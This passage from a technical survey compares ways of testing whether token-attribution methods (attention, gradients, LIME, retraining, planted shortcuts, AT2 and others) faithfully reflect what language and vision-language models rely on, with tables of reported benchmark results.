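Value Zeroing's head start wasn't decisive in Huang and Chan's experiments. They removed tokens 5% at a time from film reviews and reading-comprehension passages and measured how often the predicted label changed, with higher scores being better. With Llama-3.1-8B, Value Zeroing averaged 0.286, attention from the last layer 0.276 and random scores 0.231. With Mistral-7B, attention came first with 0.302, followed by Value Zeroing with 0.283 and random scores with 0.238. Huang and Chan point out that counting changed labels instead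 of changes in probability may have reduced Value Zeroing's advantage.

### The first ERASER results

The problem already appears in the first results on ERASER, the benchmark that introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens by attention, by gradients and by LIME. Their classifiers are old by current standards. Most fed BERT's vectors into an LSTM with a single attention layer, but those for the two datasets with the longest documents, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, used older word vectors instead.

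The first number in each cell of the table is comprehensiveness, averaged over several cut-offs. The second is agreement with the evidence that people marked, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / 0.506 | 0.046 / 0.016 | 0.006 / 0.014 | −0.001 / 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.525 | 0.024 / 0.072 | 0.028 / 0.073 | 0.000 / 0.074 |
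| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.417 | 0.142 / 0.385 | 0.187 / 0.280 | 0.058 / 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.235 | 0.059 / 0.232 | 0.212 / 0.291 | 0.034 / 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.244 | 0.077 / 0.224 | 0.213 / 0.208 | 0.029 / 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.606 | 0.124 / 0.585 | 0.223 / 0.544 | 0.072 / 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.395 | 0.180 / 0.416 | 0.437 / 0.513 | 0.081 / 0.357 |

LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. These scores don't show whether it is the most faithful of the three methods or does well because it learns from masked inputs and comprehensiveness is also measured by masking.

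The random column matters as much as the others. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, attention's comprehensiveness of 0.080 is little evidence that the top words mattered, because random words score 0.072. On e-SNLI, attention did worse than random on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

### Comparing with random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make the comparison with random tokens their main result. They count how often random tokens do just as well on a particular text. ERASER reports the average of ten random orderings, so they aren't quite right to criticise it for having no random baseline, but an average over a dataset doesn't show how often this happens on a particular text.

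In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. The probability is 0.72 with only those two words left and 0.50 with no text at all, so the share of the prediction that survives is

$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}=0.79$$

The researchers then keep 50 random sets of the same size and calculate this share for each. If the set chosen by attention beats 46 of them, attention's win rate is 92%.

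That calculation deletes all the other words. A second replacement rule fills the gaps with text from other examples in the dataset, leaving out words that indicate a label. In the example, this puts words such as "slow" and "familiar" around "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the win rate drops to 44% with the same model and ranking.

A useless ranking should beat a random choice of tokens about half the time, or slightly less because ICE counts ties as losses. If a text has five tokens and the test keeps one, the random choice matches the ranking's choice a fifth of the time, so a useless ranking should win 40% of the time. In a sentence of 20 tokens, where the test keeps four, exact matches are too rare to matter.

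Basu and Chakraborty applied this to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples from each of four English tasks. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) and of full reviews (IMDB), the relation between two sentences (e-SNLI), and the topic of news articles (AG News). They kept the top 20% of tokens and averaged attention over all layers and heads. The table gives attention's win rates in percent, first under deletion and then under replacement.

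| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
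| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The most striking case is Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention wins 86.4% of the time under deletion but 42.6% under replacement. The gradient ranking's win rate hardly changes, at 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients if tested only by deletion, but far worse if tested only by replacement.

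That case is an outlier, though. Across the 21 pairings of seven models with three short-text tasks, attention's win rate was higher with deletion than with replacement in two thirds, but the median difference was only 1.7 points. On IMDB, the win rate was higher with replacement for four of the seven models, and the gap was more than 20 points for the two Llama models. Basu and Chakraborty think this is because deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text.

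They also report that 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method had win rates below 50% under deletion, and call these rankings "anti-faithful". Fourteen are gradient rankings and four are attention rankings. The label is too strong for many of them. Nine lie between 45% and 50%, and only two are below 40%: the gradient rankings for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%). Their confidence intervals for some other win rates extend 2 to 5.5 points either way, so several of the 18 are probably indistinguishable from chance.

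Some failures are real, such as those on a few SST-2 sentences where the gradient ranking for Llama-3.1 placed "a" above words like "gorgeous" and did worse than every random set under both rules.

Comparing with random sets also reduces the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, because both texts have lost the same number of tokens. Some of the problem remains, because a random set matches the ranking's set in size but not in position or kind of word. Removing four adjacent words, for example, may leave a more natural text than removing four scattered ones. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two replacement rules as strong evidence that a ranking is faithful. That seems reasonable, although both rules could be wrong in the same way.

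Their results for BERT show a different problem. In 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and method, the share of texts on which the ranking was significantly better than random was exactly 0%. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. They correct for testing many texts at once with the Benjamini-Hochberg method at a false discovery rate of 10%, so in a dataset of 500 texts, either at least 50 are significant or none are. A ranking could beat every random set on 49 texts, and the reported share could still be 0%. More random sets would fix this, but each one requires another run of the model.

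### Removing tokens and retraining

A model trained on texts with missing words should react less to the gaps themselves. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test first developed for images, uses this idea. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They rank the tokens of every text in the dataset, replace the top 10% with a mask symbol, train a new model on the result and measure how well it does. They repeat this for the top 20%, 30% and so on. If the ranking is faithful, performance should fall faster than when they mask random tokens.

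Redundant words can make a faithful ranking look unfaithful in this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great" alone. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model can learn to use "liked", so its performance stays high. In Recursive ROAR, Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the ranking with each retrained model before masking the next 10%. "Liked" should then rank first and be masked in the next round.

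The summary score is the area between the ranking's performance curve and the curve for a random ranking, divided by the largest possible area. A score of 100% would mean that performance fell immediately to the level it reaches when every token is masked. The table gives the scores for BiLSTMs on some of the datasets that Jain and Wallace used.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
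|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% |
| Anemia | 7.6% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% |
| SST | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. Attention beats both random masking and plain gradients on all five datasets, though on anemia records the differences are within the uncertainty. Its weak correlation with leave-one-out scores on the same kind of model would suggest a much worse result. Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a transformer, but left out its attention because there is no agreed way to turn its many heads into one ranking.

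However, ROAR trains a new model for every point on the curve, so it tests whether the ranking finds words that are useful to models of this type, rather than words the original model uses. The original model might ignore a useful word, and ROAR would still score a ranking higher for placing that word near the top. Retraining a large language model for each step and each ranking is also impractical.

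Another fault is that masking can leak the correct label. Suppose the ranking marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, so the researchers mask it there but leave it in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues say this leakage can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

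In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid the leakage by fine-tuning the model once on texts with random tokens masked, up to a fixed fraction of each text. They then use this model to test every ranking. Hase and colleagues had trained classifiers on masked text for a similar reason.

F-Fidelity also limits how much the test itself removes. If fine-tuning removed up to a fraction $\beta$ of the $n$ tokens in a text, and the ranking marks $s$ tokens as important, the test removes at random the following share of those $s$ tokens:

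$$\alpha=\min\left(\alpha_{0},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share the researcher would otherwise choose. For example, take a text of 100 tokens with 40 marked as important. With $\alpha_0=0.5$, the test would remove 20 of them. If $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 10 tokens, so $\alpha$ becomes 0.25 and the text stays within the range seen in fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues checked these tests by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a reasonably good ranking and seeing whether each test put the resulting versions in the right order. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with rankings from a method called Grad-CAM, ROAR put them almost exactly in reverse. When removing the top pixels, its correlation was 0.99, where −1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for plain removal without fine-tuning and −0.60 for F-Fidelity.

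On text, F-Fidelity had little room to improve on plain removal, which already ordered the noisy rankings almost perfectly with an LSTM on SST-2. Noise is also fairly easy to detect. This experiment doesn't show that F-Fidelity can do the harder task of telling whether attention or masking gives the better ranking.

A fine-tuned copy of a model may rely on different words from the original, so a test on the copy may not describe the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by fine-tuning RoBERTa on masked text and using that same model for the task. Performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets. Testing a ranking on such a model takes little enough computation that researchers can search directly for the ranking with the best score.

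Finding a ranking by maximising the test score makes the test circular again, and more directly than before. The ranking will score highest, but its score is no longer independent evidence that it is faithful. The method is still fine for someone who only wants the tokens whose removal has the largest effect.

### How many words a soft test keeps

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" tests that use the scores themselves and need no cut-off. The tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score and set the vectors of the dropped tokens to zero. A token with a score of 0.8, for example, stays in 80% of the runs. The tests then measure how much the model's output distribution changes.

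Huang and Chan noticed that this rewards methods for giving high scores in general. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 17 with attention and 8 with Value Zeroing. Random scores got 0.132 for soft sufficiency and attention got 0.052 (higher is better, unlike in ERASER), but the test had kept nearly five times as many words with random scores.

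Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.09 keep 1.15 tokens on average. With $\alpha=0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which keep 1.7. The tokens stay in the same order, but the spacing between their scores changes. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

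With this correction, attention beat random scores on average sufficiency over five datasets, by 0.493 to 0.427 on Llama and 0.461 to 0.365 on Mistral. On soft comprehensiveness, the two scored about the same (0.768 against 0.779 on Llama, and 0.507 against 0.499 on Mistral). So keeping the words that attention ranks highly preserves more of the output than keeping random words, but removing them changes the output no more than removing random words does.

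The average soft comprehensiveness scores on Llama depend heavily on one dataset, BoolQ. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1, and methods scored about 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ, but none scored above 0.82 on the other four datasets. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, has the highest average, 0.919. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, below attention (0.567) and Value Zeroing (0.568).

### Planted shortcuts

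In all of these tests, researchers infer which words matter from the model's behaviour. They can instead build a model for which they already know the answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting artificial words in the training data.

In one test, researchers invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that appear nowhere in the original texts. They inserted these tokens as shortcuts into copies of some training texts and labeled each copy by a rule, for example that "#0" always means negative. The copies enlarged the dataset by 20%. On a test set in which every text contained a shortcut, models trained with the copies classified at least 99.7% of the texts correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The first group must therefore have used the inserted tokens, so a faithful ranking should put them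 at the top.

The test used three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counts only if a second one is also present, and a pair whose order decides the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that appeared at the top of the ranking, as a range over two sentiment datasets and one dataset of toxic comments. "Gradients" means the length of each token's gradient, and LIME used 3,000 maskings per text.

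| Shortcut | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, LIME | BERT, gradients | BERT, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.37–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Token in context | 0.50–0.54 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Ordered pair | 0.51–0.56 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.71–0.78 |

On BERT, gradients find the two-token shortcuts more reliably than masking does. In ERASER's removal test, LIME, a masking method, did much better than gradients on all five datasets where the model used BERT. This difference is what one would expect if circularity produced LIME's lead, but it isn't proof, because the models and settings differ.

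Small choices also mattered a lot. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered the share below 0.5. LIME found 67% of the single tokens in toxic comments with 100 maskings and 98% with 1,000.

Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results. This addresses the concern that redundancy makes the test unfair to masking. If a planted "#0" indicates a negative label and the review is negative anyway, removing "#0" may change nothing.

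For attention, the closest evidence to a test with known important tokens comes from Pruthi and colleagues' gender classifiers, which needed the pronouns. After ordinary training, these models gave most of their attention to pronouns, so attention would have passed such a test. After training with a penalty on that attention, it would have failed. For masking in a large language model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to serve as the known answer, and ContextCite usually ranked them first.

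Madsen and colleagues consider planting shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they review, but limited in scope. A model may process a text with a planted shortcut quite differently from an ordinary text, where the evidence is spread over many words. Passing the test therefore shows that a ranking can expose a simple shortcut, but is weaker evidence of how well the ranking describes a prediction made without one.

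### Why human highlights test only plausibility

Human-annotated evidence, which many datasets already include, is a poor test of faithfulness because people mark the words that justify the correct label, usually without seeing the model. A ranking that correctly put a planted "#0" first would get no credit for it on this test.

The ERASER results show that a ranking can agree well with people's judgments but score poorly on comprehensiveness. On Evidence Inference, a set of medical trial reports, attention's agreement with people was 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness was −0.002, within 0.001 of the random result. Across the seven datasets, attention agreed best with people on five but never had the highest comprehensiveness.

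For three models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the top tokens in attention and gradient rankings overlapped with human highlights, and compared this with how often each ranking beat random tokens on the same text. They found almost no correlation between the two. The six correlations lay between −0.018 and 0.033, each calculated over 351 to 493 texts.

GPT-2 is a weak case for this comparison because it can't do the task. In a separate check with several prompts, it got only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI labels right, about the same as guessing among three labels, so there is little reason to expect it to rely on the words people would. But Mistral and DeepSeek, both much larger, showed no correlation either.

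### What a sound test includes

A fair comparison of attention with masking needs at least one method of removing tokens that was not used to produce either ranking. If the masking scores come from deletion, for instance, the test can also replace tokens with text from other examples. The removal method also has to suit the model. Mask symbols suit BERT, which was trained with them, but not GPT-2. In Basu and Chakraborty's check on SST-2, attention's win rate for GPT-2 was 59.8% under deletion and about 13% with mask symbols.

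The tokens selected by each ranking should be compared with many random sets of the same size from the same text, with ties counted as half a win. Sets chosen by position, such as the last 20% of tokens, are also useful baselines because attention often favours particular positions. A ranking that does no better than these baselines gives no evidence that it reflects the importance of the words themselves. In a soft test, every method should retain the same expected number of words.

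The test should both keep and remove the top tokens, at several cut-offs and with more than one prompt. For GPT-2 on German text, attention's win rate rose from 47.2% when Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 10% of tokens to 66.6% when they kept half. On SST-2, it ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% depending on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on French text at a 20% cut-off, it was 15.8% in their main results but near 50% in their check of cut-offs. A difference of a few points between two methods in one setting therefore means very little.

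Finally, the researcher should test the ranking on at least one case where the important tokens are already known. For a small classifier, the researcher can plant a shortcut in the training data. If the model is a language model that can't be retrained, the researcher can add a false fact or an instruction to the prompt that visibly changes the output. The researcher then has to delete the added text and confirm that the output changes back, because the model may have had another reason for its response.

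## Can gradients or learned head weights make attention more faithful?

An attention weight doesn't show whether more attention to a token would raise or lower the output, or whether the head it comes from matters to the prediction. Some methods multiply attention by its gradient to show the direction of the effect. Others use masking scores to learn a weight for each head. In tests so far, learned head weights do at least as well as gradients and take far less computation per explanation, but those tests closely resemble the way the head weights were trained.

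### Multiplying attention by its gradient

The gradient of an attention weight is how fast the model's output $f$ would rise if that weight grew and the other weights and vectors in its layer stayed the same. If $g$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to a head's output, then

$$\alpha_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_j}=g\cdot(\alpha_j\tilde v_j)$$

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient measures how far the token's weighted value vector points in the direction that raises the prediction. Contribution weights measure how far the same vector points in the direction of the layer's output, which may point away from the predicted class.

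The table applies this to the earlier three-token head in two models. The head's output raises the probability of the predicted class in the first model and lowers it in the second.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Product if the output supports the class | Product if it opposes the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

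Attention ranks A first in both models. With the gradient, B comes first in one model and C in the other, so the ranking now depends on the prediction being explained.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf built on this idea in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They replace rollout's attention matrix for layer $b$ with

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathrm{mean}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right]$$

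and multiply the matrices across layers, as rollout does. $\nabla A$ holds the gradients of the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. $R$ is the relevance of each attention weight, meaning the share of the output score that a separate backward calculation assigns to it. $I$ is the identity matrix, as in rollout. As *XAI for Transformers* (2022) notes, the same group also has a version that combines gradients with the attention scores themselves.

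*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the method outperformed attention-only baselines on image transformers and a text classification task. But the method discards negative products, so its scores can't show which tokens opposed a prediction. Because it discards them before averaging over heads, a token that supports the prediction in one head and opposes it equally in another, with products of 0.3 and −0.3, scores 0.15 instead of zero.

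Gradients also describe the effects of small changes, and masking a token is a large change. Going by the product in the example, losing token A should lower the head's output by 0.07, but deleting A raises it by 0.63.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM adapts the idea to language models that write text. For each new token, it takes the gradient of that token's logit with respect to the attention output at the last position. Input token $i$ then gets the following score in layer $k$:

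$$H_i^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c^{(k)}\,\lambda_i^{(k)}\,v_{ic}^{(k)}\right)$$

where $w_c$ is the gradient for entry $c$ of the attention output, $v_{ic}$ is that entry of the token's value vector, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight of a single head, this would be exactly the positive part of attention times its gradient. But Huang and Chan replace the softmax weights with the raw query-key matches, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This spreads the scores over more tokens and can reveal words that resemble the most attended one.

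The table compares Grad-ELLM with plain attention from the last layer. Each cell gives attention's score first and Grad-ELLM's second, and higher is better throughout. The soft tests are the corrected versions, in which every method keeps the same expected number of words.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.768 / 0.919 | 0.507 / 0.520 | 0.416 / 0.420 |
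| Soft sufficiency | 0.493 / 0.487 | 0.461 / 0.454 | 0.619 / 0.593 |
| Label changes as top tokens go | 0.276 / 0.269 | 0.302 / 0.271 | Not tested |

Grad-ELLM's one large lead, on Llama-3.1-8B, comes from a single dataset, BoolQ. It is slightly behind attention on sufficiency for all three models. It also fell behind attention on both soft tests with Llama-3.1-8B when Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original text and let only the token vectors change.

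These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the gradient, because Grad-ELLM also changes the attention weights and uses more layers. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers, from 1 to 32, separately for each dataset and model, using the same soft tests they report. The attention baseline had no such tuning. The rescaled weights may also rank the top tokens less accurately. With ordinary softmax weights, Grad-ELLM's label-change score on Llama-3.1-8B rises from 0.269 to 0.284, which is above attention's, but on Mistral it stays at 0.270.

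Grad-ELLM is nearly as fast as attention. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 0.32 seconds per text, compared with 0.31 for attention and 45.2 for Value Zeroing, which has to run the model once for every token.

### Better results without gradients

MACS, Lan and colleagues' score that multiplies each token's strongest attention across layers, uses no gradients. Its success at finding answer words was mostly evidence of plausibility, but they also tested its faithfulness on the same 350 questions. They hid up to 20% of the passage from Llama 3.1-8B by blocking attention to it, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens. The "removal gap" in the table is how much closer the answer stays to its original wording when the lowest-ranked tokens are hidden first than when the highest-ranked are.

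| Method | Finding answer words | Removal gap | Peak memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 16.1 GB | 7.46 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42.6 GB | 3.04 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 16.3 GB | 1.66 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24.1 GB | 3.49 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 18.0 GB | 5.69 |

MACS does about as well as AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through the network, and both do much better than rollout. AtMan scores low even though it ranks tokens by suppressing attention to them and the test also blocks attention to tokens. Using an intervention similar to the test's therefore doesn't guarantee a high score.

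The memory and speed figures come from a separate set of 70 news articles. The figures for rollout and AtMan cover only the articles that those methods could finish processing, so they probably make both methods look more efficient than they are.

The strongest-head rule isn't the main reason for MACS's success. When Lan and colleagues averaged over heads instead of taking the maximum, the score for finding answer words fell only to 0.570, still slightly above AttnLRP's. Removing the minimum of 0.2 per layer lowered it further, to 0.546. Spreading attention on earlier output tokens over the prompt made almost no difference (0.600 without it). They ran these checks only on finding answer words, so it isn't clear which parts of the method help with faithfulness. A comparison with a simple average of attention over layers and heads would also have been useful, but they didn't include one.

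For about 98% of questions, MACS ranked the answer words best before the model began to write them. This suggests its scores reflect the model looking up the answer, not just matching a word it has already written to the same word in the passage.

### How relevance passes through the softmax

AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score back one layer at a time, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In a linear network, the final scores equal leave-one-out scores. Attention isn't linear, because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input.

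*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of propagating relevance through attention. CP-LRP, from *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

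They computed leave-one-out scores for BERT on film reviews by blocking attention to one token at a time. The table gives each method's mean Pearson correlation with those scores. It also gives the gap between the model's output when the least relevant tokens are removed first and its output when the most relevant are removed first. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
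|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout's correlation with masking scores, about 0.7 in Abnar and Zuidema's small verb classifier, almost disappears here.

Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but barely changed it on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because words in longer texts depend on each other more. They also conclude that the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since bypassing it only in the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55. On IMDB, however, bypassing it in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from bypassing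 it in the first seven to nine layers.

Both relevance methods have larger removal gaps than leave-one-out, especially on IMDB, where the researchers removed blocks of 16 tokens. Leave-one-out can miss words that matter only together, so a method that doesn't match it isn't necessarily worse at finding important groups of words.

Why would sending relevance through the softmax hurt? You and colleagues point out that softmax produces positive weights even when no input provides any evidence, and that AttnLRP's rule relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. The rule for the score $Z_j$ behind attention weight $A_j$ is

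$$R_{Z_j}=Z_j\left(R_{A_j}-A_j\sum_m R_{A_m}\right)$$

where $R$ is relevance. A further problem is visible in the formula. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the attention weights, but it does change the relevance. In the three-token head, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the head's relevance equals its output of 0.37, the scores receive −0.18, 0.11 and 0. Subtracting 3 from each score leaves the head's output exactly the same, but they now receive 0.10, −0.38 and 0.21.

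You et al. prove a related fault in AttnLRP: the way it divides relevance between factors can depend on the order in which the network multiplies them. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, equal splitting gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any one to zero makes the product zero. In two small attention networks without a softmax that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

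The evidence on transformers comes only from BERT, and You et al. don't propose a remedy. But the evidence is a reason not to assume that a more complete backward calculation must give scores closer to the effects of masking.

### AT2: one coefficient per head

A researcher can also let masking scores determine how to use attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this in AT2, short for Attribution with Attention. Instead of averaging over useful and useless heads alike, AT2 learns one coefficient for each head:

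1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and the response that the model wrote to it.
2. For each example, hide every source token with a probability of one half by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads. Record the log-odds of the original sentence of the response. Do this 32 times with different random maskings.
3. From the unmasked run, record how much attention each head paid to each source token while the model wrote the sentence, averaged over the sentence's tokens.
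4. Start with equal coefficients and adjust them until the summed scores of the tokens left in each masking correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded log-odds.

The score of source $s$, which may be a token or a whole sentence, is then

$$w(s)=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where $\theta_{lh}$ is the coefficient of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention from that head. This is a linear surrogate like ContextCite's, except that ContextCite fits new weights for every text. AT2 fits its coefficients once and scores new texts from attention alone.

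Suppose one head gives the token "27" a weight of 0.3 and "the" 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The plain average ranks "the" first, by 0.3 to 0.2. If training gives the heads coefficients of 1 and 0.1, "27" scores 0.31 and "the" 0.15. These scores are only relative because training by correlation doesn't fix their size, so a score of 0.31 doesn't mean that the log-odds would fall by 0.31.

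The learned coefficients also look sensible in the earlier football report example. The head with the highest coefficient attends to words closely related to the answer, while the head with the coefficient nearest zero attends to unrelated parts of the report.

### Accuracy and speed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with average attention, the size of the gradient at each token, and surrogates fitted to each text with 32 to 256 maskings. On 400 test examples per dataset, they measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and the fall in log-probability after removing the top five sources.

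For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the sources were words or sentences in news articles, encyclopedia pages and web search results. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which was trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, the sources also included the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

AT2 did better than average attention and gradients in both settings, and about as well as surrogates fitted with many maskings of the same text. The clearest gain was on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. This supports the idea that averaging caused much of attention's poor performance on that model and that individual heads still held useful information.

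The training data mattered surprisingly little. Coefficients trained on general instructions did about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Training AT2 takes roughly 64,000 model runs (2,000 × 32). Once trained, it scored a response in less than half the time of one ordinary run on Llama-3.1-8B and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass for gradients, including the time to recompute attention weights that weren't stored. A text-specific surrogate needs at least 32 runs per response for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses fewer runs overall after about 2,000 responses. Direct masking is better for explaining only a few dozen responses.

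Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten prompts. HotpotQA questions need facts from two passages, and the prompt also includes several irrelevant ones. The model answered each question, AT2 ranked the passages by their influence on the answer, and the model answered again with only the top passages. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by surrogates with 32 maskings.

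AT2 may beat the surrogates because a surrogate fitted to 32 maskings of one text is noisy, while AT2's coefficients draw on 64,000 maskings. The result shows that AT2 finds useful passages, but it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a passage can help the second answer without having influenced the first.

### Extending AT2 to images

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same method to models that reason in text about an image. They want to show, while the model is still writing, which part of the image each reasoning step relied on.

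The VStream method uses a separate image model, DINOv3, to divide the picture into regions, typically 16 to 128. It then learns one coefficient per attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 random maskings each. This training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. VStream measures the effect of a masking as the change in a reasoning step's log-probability when the model can't attend to the masked regions.

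The table gives averages over five kinds of task, including maths, science and documents, for two of the four models tested. The last column is the time needed to explain ten tokens with Qwen3-VL.

| Method | LDS, Qwen3-VL-8B | Top-5 drop | LDS, GLM-4.1V-9B | Top-5 drop | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.020 |
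| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 2.60 |
| TAM (uses internal activations) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.90 |
| VStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.024 |

VStream's lead over AttnLRP and TAM is too small to mean much, but VStream is about 80 to 110 times as fast. It does much better than average attention, which takes almost the same time.

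Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 rather than zero, probably because they are all positive. Their sum is higher when a masking leaves more regions visible, which usually also makes the model's original words more probable. Average attention's LDS of 0.40 is therefore only a little better than that of scores with no information about which regions matter.

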